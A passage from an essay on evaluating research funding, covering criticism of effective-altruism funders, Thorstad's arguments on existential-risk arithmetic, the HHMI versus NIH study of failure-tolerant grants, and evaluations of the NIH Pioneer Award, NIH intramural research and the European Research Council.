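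In the LessWrong discussion of *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, a reader objected that a funder that moves to a project with higher expected value should raise its estimate of its own effectiveness. Hoffman agreed that the estimate should rise somewhat, but did not agree that the rise confirms anything: "You could just be getting more credulous." The shrinkage example supports him. A funder that switched from typical grants to the grant it valued at 1,000 would record a thousandfold improvement before seeing any results, although its best guess should be about fourfold.

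Some replies weakened details of Hoffman's argument. One reader found a 2012 post in which GiveWell questioned the evidence for VillageReach, a charity Hoffman thought GiveWell had dropped without clearly admitting a probable mistake. Another argued that Karnofsky could want a board seat because he had useful views to add, without believing he knew better than OpenAI's managers. Hoffman called this a decent alternative explanation.

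The more serious disagreement was over Hoffman's complaint that GiveWell had stopped following data on malaria cases in areas where a charity it recommended had handed out bed nets. A critic replied that malaria can rise or fall for many reasons, so noisy local figures should not overturn randomised trials, and that GiveWell would learn more by checking that people received and used the nets. I think the critic has the stronger argument where good trials exist. But the same reasoning makes Hoffman's complaint stronger for alignment, where there are no trials and later results are the only test.

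Others on the Effective Altruism Forum said that GiveWell had earned its credibility by publishing its reasoning, since readers could judge whether it decided better than they would. Hoffman answered that an organization can be easy to audit without having audited itself. Published reasoning is less useful in AI safety because few donors can judge a technical argument about alignment.

Hoffman wanted donors to see audited results before they gave more, and he accepted that this would delay good programmes along with bad ones. The delay could do great harm if dangerous AI systems are only a few years away. A funder can shorten it by reporting on smaller steps, such as whether a grantee solved the problem it set out to solve. A year after his essay, Hoffman found that EA Funds, which let small donors delegate their giving, didn't report even that. It listed grants and dollar amounts but nothing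 about outcomes. A year is a short time for research to produce results, but it's long enough to report what grantees have done.

### Whether the stakes are astronomical

Some defenders of AI safety grants would say none of this matters much, because the stakes are so large. If humanity could last for millions of years, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction might be worth more than anything a health charity can do. The philosopher David Thorstad has disputed this in several papers. In *High risk, low reward*, he argued that reducing existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, is worth less the higher those risks are.

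Counterintuitively, cutting this century's extinction risk by one percentage point is worth less when the risk per century is higher. Suppose every century of survival has the same value and every century carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. Humanity can then expect to survive four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk is 2 percent per century, removing this century's risk raises the expected number from 49 to 50. Both changes are worth one century, which is a great deal but not astronomical. A cut of one percentage point is therefore worth a twentieth of a century in the first case and half a century in the second.

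The result changes if risk is high now but will soon be very low, an assumption Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. With a 20 percent risk this century and 0.1 percent in every later one, removing this century's risk is worth 200 centuries. Thorstad doubts the hypothesis and, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), found the arguments for it too weak if they do not appeal to AI. A donor might believe that well-aligned AI would protect humanity from later dangers. But the donor then needs two speculative forecasts, one that a grant will help alignment succeed and another about what happens after it does.

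Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticised the calculations themselves. Some use cumulative risk, the chance of extinction at any time over a vast period. This makes an enormous achievement look small, because giving humanity even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a million centuries would require holding the risk in every century to about one in 72,000. Other calculations ignore background risk, although preventing an AI catastrophe is worth less if a war or a pandemic is likely to end humanity soon afterwards. Still others neglect population dynamics, for instance by assuming that future populations will grow to fill whatever room they have.

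Rendall, in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, replied that giving humanity a very low chance of lasting a billion years would be overconfident. He also questioned the common figure of a 0.1 percent annual extinction risk, which another economist had suggested was at least ten times too high. If 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent are equally credible, humanity's expected future is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500 years. A constant annual risk of about 0.018 percent, which is much closer to the lower figure than to the higher one, would give the same result. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, also rejected Thorstad's conclusion and gave 10⁵² as an example of how many future people there might be.

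Averaging does favour the optimists, because the longest possible futures dominate the total, but that is also its weakness. With 10⁵² lives at stake, a one-in-10³⁰ chance of making the difference would be worth 10²² lives in expectation, and a donor could not determine from any evidence whether the chance was that high or a billion times lower. This is very close to the mugger's argument. A donor who accepts shrinkage would want some independent reason to believe both that the future could be so vast and that the grant could secure it.

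Thorstad's objections do not apply to the case for protecting people alive now, and Thorstad allows that reducing existential risk may still be valuable. If a $160 million grant saved 8,000 present lives in expectation, as in the hopeful case of the earlier example, each life would cost $20,000. If it saved 80, as in the other case, each would cost $2 million.

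## The study comparing HHMI and NIH scientists

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) provides the best-known evidence that bold funding terms work. It compared scientists supported by HHMI with similar scientists funded by NIH, the largest public funder of biomedical research in the United States. On the paper's preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment nearly doubled the number of papers a scientist placed in the top 1 percent by citations. An effect that large would make the terms of a grant one of the most important things a funder decides. But HHMI selects its scientists carefully, so the estimate is reliable only to the extent that the study separates the effect of HHMI's terms from the effect of its selection.

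### Why tolerating failure could help

The theory came from *Motivating Innovation* (2011) by Manso, one of the study's three authors. It models a person who works for two periods and can use one of two methods in each. The conventional method has a known chance of success, while the new method's chance is unknown and at first looks lower. But if the new method works once, the person has reason to think it is better than the conventional one, so trying it yields information as well as a possible success.

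Suppose the conventional method works 60 percent of the time, while the new method has a 45 percent chance of always working and a 55 percent chance of never working. A researcher who uses the conventional method in both periods can expect 1.2 successes. One who tries the new method first, and returns to the conventional one if it fails, can expect 1.23. If the funder drops anyone who fails in the first period, the first researcher can expect 0.96 successes and the second only 0.9, so the threat of losing the grant makes the conventional method the better choice.

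Guaranteed funding alone isn't enough to encourage exploration, because someone who has it might do nothing. Manso therefore included shirking as a third choice, and found that the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure and rewards late success. Someone who succeeds and then fails earns less than someone who fails and then succeeds, and can earn less even than someone who fails twice. Early success is more likely with the conventional method, so rewarding it would encourage people to stick with that method.

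The funder also has to commit in advance to keep paying after an early failure, even if stopping would look sensible by then. It also has to give prompt feedback so that people can abandon bad ideas. Manso found that threats to end funding discourage shirking but also push people towards the conventional method, and that either effect can be larger.

Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory game in which players ran a lemonade stand. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80 percent of players whose contract tolerated early failure and rewarded later success ended up with the best location for their stand, compared with 60 percent of those on a fixed wage and 40 percent of those on ordinary pay for performance. This supports the mechanism, though running a lemonade stand in a game is very different from a career in biology. AEA RCT Registry's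 *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. In March 2026 the registry still listed it as ongoing, with an end date in April.

### How the two funders differed

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and urged him to drop the third, a method for targeting genes in mammalian cells. NIH gave him the grant, and he put almost all his effort into the third project anyway. He later wrote that if he hadn't gotten strong data in time, his funding would have ended abruptly. He got the data, NIH renewed the grant in 1984, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2007.

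Azoulay and colleagues used the story to suggest that a more cautious scientist would have followed the advice. But an NIH grant paid for the discovery, and a grant for stated projects left Capecchi more freedom in practice than its terms did.

The usual NIH grant for an individual laboratory, the R01, pays for a particular project. HHMI instead appoints individual scientists, who stay at their universities. In the 1990s the two arrangements differed in several ways that matter in Manso's theory.

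| Term | NIH R01 grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Time before renewal | Typically three to five years | Usually five years; three or seven for some ranks |
| First review | As demanding as any other | Lenient |
| If the funder doesn't renew | The money stops | Two more years of support while winding down |
| Feedback | Critiques of applications, uneven in quality | Detailed advice from leading scientists, and annual meetings |
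| What the funder chooses | A project with defined aims | A person, who may change direction |

HHMI was lenient in practice, dropping 15.5 percent of investigators at the first review and 28 percent of the remainder at the second. A scientist's publication and citation counts had no detectable effect on the first decision but a clear effect on the second. Investigators submitted only their five most notable papers, although half had published 25 or more in the first five years. This review process comes close to Manso's prescription of tolerating early failure and rewarding long-term success.

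The difference in grant length was smaller than the study sometimes implies. Its summary of the two funders gives three years for an R01, but José Luis Ricón pointed out in a 2020 review on the blog Nintil that fewer than one R01 in ten runs for three years or less. The study pooled several decades of grants, and elsewhere it gives three to five years as typical. The two funders probably differed more in what a scientist risked by changing direction. Azoulay wrote in the teaching case *Funding Breakthrough Research at the NIH* (2015) that under NIH grants "meandering exploration" was a risk for any scientist and "bordered on career suicide" for one without tenure.

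### Building a fair comparison

The treated group consisted of 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in 1993, 1994 or 1995. The study excluded three others who had withdrawn voluntarily. Near-miss applicants would have been the natural comparison group, but the study had no information on them. HHMI's reviewers also gave letter grades instead of continuous scores, which ruled out comparing people just above and below a cutoff.

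The study instead compared HHMI scientists with 393 winners of early-career prizes, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. Elite juries choose the winners for their promise, much as HHMI does. But the prizes are small, one-off grants (for example, $60,000 a year for four years), so the winners still needed money from NIH.

The HHMI scientists had stronger records from the start. By the time of appointment, the average HHMI scientist had published 33 papers and the average prize winner 25. The gap was proportionally wider for papers in the top 1 percent by citations, with averages of 8.5 and 3.7. HHMI scientists had also raised more from NIH, about $1.5 million compared with $1.1 million. The authors tried to remove these differences in three steps.

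They first estimated each scientist's probability of appointment from characteristics that HHMI's administrators had said mattered or that seemed relevant, including highly cited papers since opening a laboratory, NIH funding, career age, sex and type of research. Highly cited papers predicted appointment well, but NIH funding didn't. The authors then removed four HHMI scientists whose records were too outstanding to match with anyone else's, and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment, mostly because they hadn't yet published an influential paper from their own laboratory. That left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 controls.

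They next gave more weight to the controls who looked most like HHMI scientists. Each control's weight is proportional to *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the control's estimated probability of appointment. A prize winner with a 50 percent probability therefore counts nine times as much as one with a 10 percent probability. The weighted controls resemble the HHMI group on everything the authors measured.

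Finally, the study compared the change in each group's output instead of its level. Suppose HHMI scientists go from 10 strong papers before appointment to 20 afterwards, while the weighted controls go from 8 to 14. The HHMI group ends up six papers ahead, but it was already two ahead, so the estimated effect is four. Comparing changes removes the influence of any trait that stays constant, such as diligence or intelligence, but not of something that changes, such as an idea that was about to produce results when HHMI made its choice.

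The preferred estimate combines all three steps. It compares 1986–94 with 1998–2006, so it excludes the years immediately after most of the appointments.

### What happened after appointment

The effect was larger for more highly cited papers. The percentages below are estimates of how much an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's output, based on three of the study's methods.

| Papers | Simple comparison of the groups | Before-and-after change, without weights | Before-and-after change, with weights (preferred) |
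|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 19% | 39% |
| Top 25% by citations | 67% | 24% | 31% |
| Top 5% | 108% | 34% | 55% |
| Top 1% | 162% | 44% | 97% |

The study ranked each paper against others from the same year, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. A life-science paper from 1980 needed 98 citations to reach the top 5 percent, and one from 2000 needed 57.

The final sample had only 69 HHMI scientists, so even the preferred figures are imprecise. The standard error on the 97 percent estimate implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 23 to 215 percent. The study also counted highly cited papers, which isn't the same as measuring the chance of a breakthrough, because a scientist can have several papers in the top 1 percent without any of them changing a field. *We Need a New Science of Progress*, an essay that Ricón quotes, treated the two as the same when it described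 the HHMI scientists as "96 percent more likely to produce breakthrough work".

The study also compared scientists' papers with their own earlier work. A hit was a paper that ranked above the scientist's best earlier paper, and a flop was one that ranked below the worst. HHMI scientists had more of both, including 35 percent more flops. A flop by this standard could still be a respectable paper. The geneticist Iva Greenwald's lowest-ranked paper before her HHMI appointment was at the 52nd percentile, so later papers at the 32nd, 44th and 50th percentiles all counted as flops.

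HHMI scientists also showed signs of taking new directions. Their later papers shared about 10 percent fewer subject keywords with their earlier ones, relative to the controls, and a wider range of journals cited their work. Their keywords were also slightly newer to science, though this difference wasn't statistically significant in the before-and-after comparison without weights.

When HHMI scientists applied to NIH, reviewers gave them worse scores than the controls. Azoulay and colleagues saw this as a sign that NIH reviewers discourage exploration, though they acknowledged that scientists with HHMI money may put less work into their NIH applications.

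For about three years after appointment, the two groups published at similar rates. The HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four to five years, a long time for a donor who expects dangerous AI sooner. The delay fits Manso's theory, in which exploration is slow to produce results. The authors interviewed eight current and former HHMI scientists. Some had waited until their first renewal before branching out, while others had been eager to start at once on a new disease or model organism.

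### Money, prestige and students

Even if appointment caused the whole improvement, HHMI's tolerance of failure may not have been the reason. Appointment also brought a generous research budget, and the authors found that HHMI scientists published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. They argued that papers per dollar is a poor measure if good ideas are scarce, because extra money then can't buy many more of them.

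Cost matters a great deal to a funder with a fixed budget. Suppose $10 million a year can support ten scientists on generous terms or 20 on ordinary ones. If the generous terms double each scientist's output of top papers, the two options produce the same number. The generous option is better only if the extra ten scientists would have been less productive than the ten the funder chose first, or if a few exceptional papers are worth more than a larger number of very good ones.

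Prestige could also have raised citations without improving the science. Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang tested this on papers that HHMI scientists had published before their appointment. The award couldn't have improved work already in print, so any later rise in its citations relative to similar papers would reflect status. They found a small, short-lived rise, which Grant reported in *The Scientist* as 12 percent.

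"Incentives and Creativity" concludes that prestige is unlikely to explain its results. That seems right for an effect of 97 percent, but a 12 percent citation boost from prestige could raise the number of highly cited papers by more than 12 percent. If the number of papers above a given citation count falls with the square of that count, a lasting 12 percent increase in citations would put about 25 percent more papers above a fixed threshold. The measured boost faded quickly, so prestige probably contributed less than that.

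Talented students may also have contributed to the HHMI scientists' results. The 73 HHMI scientists trained 83 people who later won early-career prizes, an average of 1.1 each, compared with 0.2 for the controls. HHMI's name and money may have attracted adventurous students who then did much of the exploratory work. The laboratories would still have benefited, but if those students would have done equally good work elsewhere, science as a whole gained less than the comparison suggests.

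HHMI's feedback is also hard to provide on a large scale, because it takes elite scientists' time and its quality might fall if the programme grew. Azoulay and his co-authors doubted that their results would hold for less exceptional researchers, and he told MIT News in 2009 that their paper did not conclude that NIH should become a version of HHMI. A public agency must spread money across many institutions and defend its choices to Congress, and specific projects are easier to defend.

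### Did HHMI simply choose better scientists?

Ricón's main objection is that HHMI knew more about its candidates than the study's data captured. HHMI's judges studied each finalist's work and plans in depth, while the data consisted of counts of papers, grant totals and a few personal details. The study's best model of who won an appointment had a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit from 0 to 1) of only 0.16.

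If HHMI had chosen more or less at random among scientists with similar records, the model would fit badly but the comparison would be excellent. The poor fit is a problem if the unexplained part of HHMI's choices reflects good judgement, which Ricón thought likely. He compared the problem to choosing fund managers by their past returns. Among managers with the same five-year record, some are skilled and others were lucky. Someone who can tell them apart will pick managers who go on doing well, while the rest fall back.

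The same thing could happen with biologists. Suppose every scientist in both groups produces two top papers a year before appointment. Afterwards, those with lasting ability continue at two, while those who were lucky fall to one. If 90 percent of the HHMI group and half of the controls have lasting ability, the HHMI group will then average 1.9 and the controls 1.5, a gap of 27 percent even if the funding has no effect. If lasting ability meant four papers a year, and the lucky had matched that rate before appointment but still fell to one, the gap would be 48 percent. Selection could therefore produce a gap of 43 percent fairly easily, but a gap of 97 percent would require very perceptive judges or scientists who differ greatly in ability.

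The timing counts somewhat against the idea that the controls' early success was luck. If it had been, they should have started falling behind soon after HHMI made its choices, but the two groups stayed close for about three years. However, many papers published in those years would have come from work begun earlier, so the timing isn't decisive.

Ricón also argued that the controls were too weak to begin with. By the end of the period, the most successful of the 393 prize winners had 38 papers in the top 1 percent, compared with 144 for the most successful HHMI scientist. Since there were more than five times as many controls as HHMI scientists, one might expect the best control to do better. The study partly addressed this by removing the four HHMI scientists without a plausible match. But the earlier lead explains much of the later one. Before appointment, HHMI scientists had 2.3 times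 as many top-1-percent papers as the controls. Subtracting those papers from the career totals leaves about 12.5 for the average HHMI scientist and 4.2 for the average control, a ratio of 3.0. In these unadjusted figures, the lead grew by about 30 percent, a good deal less than a doubling.

His remaining point was that the simpler before-and-after estimate for top-1-percent papers is 43 percent (44 when rounded), less than half the headline figure. The researchers argued that their preferred estimate was less vulnerable to bias from earlier trends, though he wrote that they considered it more vulnerable. HHMI tended to appoint people after a run of unusually productive years. Such runs usually end, so comparing these scientists with unweighted controls, many of whom had no such run, could make HHMI's effect look too small. Weighting helps by giving more influence to controls with equally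 strong records.

However, it doesn't help if the controls' runs were luckier than those of the HHMI scientists, which was Ricón's first objection. The simpler estimate also includes the slow years just after appointment, while the preferred one mostly leaves them out. That choice alone may explain part of the gap between 43 and 97 percent.

Azoulay and colleagues anticipated the objection that HHMI picks stars and takes credit for their success. They argued that if HHMI had only been good at spotting talent, its scientists should not have produced more flops, meaning papers that fell below the scientists' own previous worst. An increase in both hits and flops looks like the result of taking bigger risks.

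This is a clever reply, but the evidence for it is weaker than the 35 percent figure suggests. The average number of flops was almost the same in both groups, at 3.48 for HHMI scientists and 3.45 for the controls. The difference appears only after adjustments, including one for how low each scientist's previous worst paper had ranked. That adjustment is reasonable, because HHMI scientists had published more papers beforehand, so their worst one had usually ranked lower. But people who publish more also have more chances to flop. With the controls weighted to resemble them, HHMI scientists had 37 percent more flops and 25 percent more papers. The share of their papers that flopped was therefore only about a tenth higher, for example 11 percent instead of 10 percent. A talented scientist on the way to running a bigger laboratory could produce more hits and more flops without taking more risks.

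The authors also tried a definition of failure that didn't depend on a scientist's own record, counting papers in the bottom quarter of their field by citations. HHMI scientists again had more of these, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They conceded that they couldn't rule out a subtler selection effect, in which HHMI's judges recognised scientists who were about to become more adventurous anyway. They doubted it because the prize winners had looked as exploratory as the HHMI scientists beforehand and had been chosen by similar juries.

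Ricón concluded that the data were compatible with the headline result but too weak to establish it. HHMI had clearly identified exceptional people, but he couldn't tell how much its funding terms had added. The terms probably helped, but by much less than the headline figure.

### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication or reanalysis of the study by late 2026. In 2020, when it had more than 400 citations, Ricón found no attempt to challenge it, and the lack of scrutiny worried him. Comparing HHMI investigators with unsuccessful nominees, using HHMI's files, would be a much better test than comparing them with early-career prize winners.

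In the closest later test, *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at major American research institutions to imagine receiving a grant that they could spend on any project. They randomly assigned the grant's size and length, then asked how it would change the professor's work. This random assignment avoids the selection problem.

Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but not professors without tenure. They also made researchers in general less concerned with speed. Changing a grant's size or length by 15 to 30 percent changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The average professor would have given up about $50,000 to have a grant last one year longer, so most seemed to want money far more than time. Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design affects who seeks it more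 than it affects what recipients do with it.

This weakens the case for small changes, such as adding a year to an ordinary grant. It has less bearing on HHMI, which combined longer support, a lenient review, a soft landing, more money and the freedom to change topics. Professors answering a survey may also struggle to predict how several years of security would affect them. The evidence on which scientists respond to such funding is also mixed. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a study of European grants that found more risk-taking among early-career winners but not among advanced ones.

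### Funding terms and the choice of a cause

HHMI took few risks in choosing whom to fund. Most of its appointees were already associate professors, and their earlier influential papers were the best predictor of appointment. The study excluded 45 prize winners as very unlikely appointees, most of whom hadn't yet published an influential paper from their own laboratory. HHMI took its risk by letting accomplished scientists work on whatever they liked. This is some evidence for giving proven researchers long and flexible grants, but it offers little guidance to a donor who wants to back a newcomer with a strange idea.

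The study can't help a donor choose which cause to support either. It compared ways of paying for research only within the life sciences and didn't examine whether that field deserved the money. At most, its result shows how much the way of paying multiplies the value of research that a funder has already decided to support.

Doubling a grant's value would change the choice between causes only if they were already close. Suppose a proven health programme is worth 90 units of good, and better terms raise the value of an alignment grant by 97 percent. To match the programme, the alignment grant would need to be worth at least 46 units on ordinary terms, or 63 if the increase were 43 percent. But the two guesses about a $160 million AI safety grant in the earlier example, 80 lives and 8,000, differ by a factor of 100, so even the study's most favourable estimate is small by comparison. If the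 research turned out to be harmful, more productive researchers could also make the harm worse.

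## Other high-risk science programmes

If HHMI's terms explain much of its scientists' success, other funders that offer long and flexible support should see similar success. NIH has an award for unusually bold scientists, and it employs researchers in its own laboratories who never apply for a grant. The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to back what it called high-risk, high-gain research. Generous support costs more per scientist, so a donor needs to know what each programme produced for its money.

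### The NIH Director's Pioneer Award

The Pioneer Award is the closest thing NIH has to an HHMI appointment. Applicants submit a CV and a research outline of about 3,000 words instead of a full proposal. Winners now receive $700,000 a year plus overheads, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's funding notice, *NIH Director’s Pioneer Award (DP1 Clinical Trial Optional)*. HHMI investigators receive roughly $1 million a year. The Pioneer Award lasts five years, while HHMI investigators typically keep their funding for about 16. The award is therefore better evidence about the effects of freedom and generous funding than about the effects of long-term security.

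The fullest evaluation, which Ricón reviewed on Nintil, covers the 35 scientists who won between 2004 and 2006. It compared them with unsuccessful finalists, HHMI investigators, R01 holders with similar records, and randomly selected R01 grants. Each scientist named up to five of their best papers, and the evaluators filled any gaps. Then 94 experts rated 1,923 papers for impact and innovation.

The experts rated the HHMI investigators' work highest, slightly above the Pioneers', followed by that of the finalists, the matched R01 holders and the randomly chosen R01 holders. About three-quarters of the Pioneers' work scored above a level that only a quarter of the matched group's work reached. The Pioneers' papers took longer to appear, as the HHMI scientists' best work did, but then collected citations somewhat faster.

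The Pioneers' advantage in citations was less consistent. Their median paper had about as many citations as the matched group's, but their average was much higher because a few papers were cited extremely often. Hits-based funders hope for this pattern. But the Pioneers published fewer than 300 papers between them, so a handful of exceptional ones could account for the whole difference in averages.

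The evaluators also drew 30 random portfolios of R01 grants, each portfolio costing as much as all the Pioneer awards together. An average R01 cost a little under half as much as a Pioneer award, and the portfolios yielded about twice as many papers as the Pioneer awards. Most of the portfolios also earned more citations in total than the Pioneer awards, as did the matched R01s.

Total citations can undervalue a programme that aims at rare successes, since a hundred little-cited papers can add up to as many citations as one outstanding paper. The evaluators therefore also compared the most cited papers, and found that a paper at the Pioneers' 90th percentile had more citations than one at the same percentile of the random portfolios. This doesn't show that the Pioneers produced more top papers for the money. Out of 300 Pioneer papers, 30 would lie above the 90th percentile, and an R01 portfolio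 of 600 papers would match that if only one in 20 had as many citations. Ricón found no per-dollar figures for the most cited work, although a hits-based funder would need them more than any other number in the evaluation.

Even the finalists, the most natural comparison group, had slightly weaker citation records than the Pioneers beforehand. The reviewers had also turned down some excellent scientists because their projects looked likely to get money elsewhere or were too close to their existing work. The finalists may therefore have been just as able as the Pioneers but planning safer work. In that case, some of the later difference came from the reviewers' choice of projects rather than from the money or the freedom.

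An earlier evaluation followed up unsuccessful applicants and found that about 80 percent had pursued their ideas at least in part, including 24 percent in full, either with other grants or without funding. If those who went ahead in part did half of what they had planned, about 52 percent of the proposed research happened without the award. The award's benefit may also include other work that those grants could fund when the award covered the original project.

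In the same evaluation, 21 Pioneers were asked how their projects had gone. Seven had changed direction and six thought their project had failed. Scientists may be slow to call their own work a failure, but 29 percent is still far below the 90 percent failure rate that Karnofsky was willing to accept.

### NIH's own laboratories

NIH spent about $5 billion on research in its own laboratories in the 2022 financial year and $39 billion on grants to universities and other institutions. Its senior in-house scientists don't write grant applications; outside boards review their past work instead, usually every four years. This should make it easier for the scientists to start projects with uncertain results. Ricón suggested in 2020 that researchers use this group to study the effects of secure funding, because nobody had compared the two systems properly.

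Ricón could offer only a rough count of Nobel Prizes. HHMI had 128 per thousand investigators, NIH's in-house programme had five per thousand, and all NIH-funded researchers together had about 0.5 per thousand. He acknowledged that these rates divide many decades of prizes by a recent headcount. They are also higher for institutions that are better at hiring future laureates.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues have since made a much larger comparison in *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants funded by National Institutes*. It covers 1,594 in-house projects and 97,054 outside grants that began between 2009 and 2019, which together produced 621,138 papers. They counted papers and citations, adjusting the citations for field and age. They also counted citations from clinical articles, as a sign that research had informed work on patients, and used a machine-learning model to predict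 which papers would receive such citations.

Outside grants produced more papers and ordinary citations per dollar than NIH's own laboratories, but the laboratories produced more clinical citations per dollar.

That reversal depends on statistical adjustment. In the raw figures, outside grants were generally better value, even on predicted clinical use, although the gap narrowed for actual clinical citations and disappeared for projects of some lengths. In-house projects came out ahead once Zheng and colleagues adjusted for each project's topic and for its lead scientist's publications, experience and collaborators. Some adjustment is necessary, because research on people or animals costs more than research on cells. The result also held when they compared each in-house project with the most similar outside grant, and then with the four most similar.

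Universities subsidise the research that NIH pays them to do, which makes outside grants look cheaper than they are. When the researchers raised the overhead costs of these grants by 30 percent to reflect the subsidy, the grants' advantage on papers and citations shrank but did not disappear, and the advantage of in-house research on clinical citations grew.

The longer in-house projects focused less on humans than comparable outside projects did, which is evidence against the idea that clinicians cite in-house research more because more of it involves patients. Zheng and colleagues think incentives explain the difference, since universities reward publications while NIH's laboratories work for a health agency. They also suggest that NIH may hire people whose interests already match its mission, but their study didn't test this. If hiring is the reason, another funder could not expect the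 same results just by copying the employment terms.

The data are also less useful for studying secure funding than their size suggests. The researchers removed 70,297 projects with renewals because a project's focus can drift over time, but these long-running projects are the most relevant to patient funding. Clinical citations take about seven years to build up, and the data end in 2020, so the clinical result comes largely from the earliest grants.

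### How the European Research Council grades its projects

The ERC awards individual researchers an average of about €2 million over five years to work on a topic they propose, with a team they choose. From 2007 to 2013 it had a budget of about €7.7 billion and funded roughly 4,400 of 43,000 applications. It has since asked panels of scientists to grade a random sample of about 40 percent of the completed projects, two years after each one ended. *The ERC pioneering years* (ERC Executive Agency, 2024) gives the results.

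| Panel's grade | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| Scientific breakthrough | 20% |
| Major scientific advance | 58% |
| Incremental contribution | 20% |
| No appreciable contribution | 2% |

The ERC barred evaluators from grading projects they had helped to select, and every panel included at least one person who had never served on an ERC panel or held an ERC grant. The panels were also supposed to rely on the content of the papers more than on citation counts.

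But they graded only ERC projects, working partly from the grantees' own final reports. Without unfunded or differently funded projects for comparison, nobody can tell whether 20 percent is high. One of the breakthroughs was Thijs Ettema's discovery of the Asgard archaea, microbes that largely settled a dispute about how complex cells fit into the tree of life. Ettema credited the grant with letting him spend a long time on a hard problem. A panel can confirm that the discovery was important, but it can't tell from the finished project whether he would have made it with other money.

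The grades also look generous. The ERC told its evaluators that a breakthrough should be "revolutionary", for instance by rapidly changing a widely accepted paradigm or by giving a field entirely new ways to work. If the sample is representative, the 4,400 grants produced about 880 breakthroughs, at a cost of nearly €9 million each. That is probably too many for all of them to be revolutionary, and many of the projects may have been excellent without meeting the definition.

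The panels judged 65 percent of the projects to have been high-risk and high-gain. By the ERC's definition, it was unclear when these projects were funded whether they could achieve their goals even with the lead researcher's best efforts. Only 22 percent of all projects received one of the bottom two grades. Even if all of these were high-risk, about two-thirds of the high-risk projects would still have produced a major advance or a breakthrough. Part of the reason may be that researchers who fail at their original aim can discover something else. The panels may also have overestimated the risks or been reluctant to give low grades.

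The ERC Executive Agency reports that the high-risk projects were more likely to yield breakthroughs. However, the same people judged both the risk and the result, after the project had finished. A surprising success can easily look riskier in hindsight than a dull one that began with the same odds.

The ERC also found that the number of breakthroughs grew along with its budget, and concluded that it hadn't begun to run out of excellent research to fund. Its president, Maria Leptin, wrote that it could support twice as much research without lowering its standards. The share of breakthroughs stayed between 16 and 25 percent from one round of grading to the next. That fits the ERC's explanation, but the same pattern would have appeared if panels had reserved the top grade for roughly the best fifth of whatever they received.

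### Winners and near-misses in Europe

The ERC ranks its applicants, so researchers can compare those just above the funding line with those just below it, which HHMI's letter grades made impossible. Ghirelli and colleagues made this comparison and, according to IZA, a labour economics institute in Bonn, found that winning a grant made no significant difference to winners' productivity overall. The exception was early-career winners of Starting Grants in physics. Winners were also more likely to get other EU grants, so the award helped their careers even where it had no visible effect on their research.

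This is better evidence on cause and effect than the panels' grades, but it applies only to applicants near the funding cutoff, and those the ERC ranked highest may have gained more. When the researchers included more applicants and compared changes in their output over time, they did find lasting benefits to productivity and scientific impact. That comparison is closer in design to the HHMI study and open to the same doubt about selection.

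A comparison near the funding cutoff can also miss rare successes. Suppose there are 200 winners and 200 near-misses, and a grant doubles the chance of a great discovery from 2 to 4 percent. We would expect eight discoveries among the winners and four among the near-misses, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The lack of a significant effect is therefore evidence against a large improvement in ordinary output, but much weaker evidence about breakthroughs.

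It is also unclear how much risk the ERC has encouraged. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, measured how novel applicants' publications were before and after they applied. Novel papers vary more in how many citations they receive and are more likely to become highly cited, although recognition often comes late. Veugelers had served on the ERC's Scientific Council, and the ERC provided the data.

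Applicants with a history of highly novel work were less likely to win. The penalty was larger for early-career researchers, and it applied even among applicants who had a paper in the top 1 percent by citations. The finding is awkward for a programme whose founding mission encouraged unconventional approaches, but it doesn't prove that the panels disliked risky proposals, because someone with a conventional record can propose something risky.

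Jean-Julien Aucouturier, by contrast, told the ERC that its grant let him start work in cognitive neuroscience when he had very little standing in the field, and that most other funders preferred people with an established record. His project on music and emotion became one of the ERC's showcase breakthroughs. A funder can take a gamble like this and still favour safer candidates on average.

The grants did not clearly make their recipients bolder either. Veugelers and colleagues found no significant increase in novelty among established winners. Early-career winners did become more novel relative to applicants who had reached the second stage and failed, but partly because the unsuccessful applicants moved to safer work. Suppose 10 percent of each group's papers are novel before the competition, and afterwards the winners rise to 11 percent while the losers fall to 8. The estimated effect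 is three percentage points, but two of those points come from the losers' decline. The researchers cautiously suggested that the unsuccessful applicants had learned that taking risks goes unrewarded. If so, a programme that rejects nine applicants in ten could discourage more risk-taking than it supports.

This differs from the HHMI study, in which the scientists explored more after their appointment. One possible reason is that ERC funding ends after five years, so winners may want solid results to show the next funder, while HHMI's investigators could count on a lenient first review.

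### Individual discretion and stopping early

A panel that has to agree may favour a proposal that everyone finds sound over one that some members love and others dislike. One remedy is to let a single person decide. ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, lets its programme directors overrule reviewers' average scores, and they have used this power to fund proposals that divided reviewers. This shows that the directors were willing to take risks, but not whether those risks paid off.

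The US National Science Foundation went further and let its officers award small exploratory grants without outside review. According to an evaluation that Veugelers and colleagues describe, the officers routinely used only a small part of the money available, even though some of the projects they funded had transformative results. Perhaps they wanted to avoid responsibility for failures. Similar programmes in France and Switzerland attracted more applications from scientists with novel records, but those scientists were no more likely to win grants in France and less likely to win them in Switzerland.

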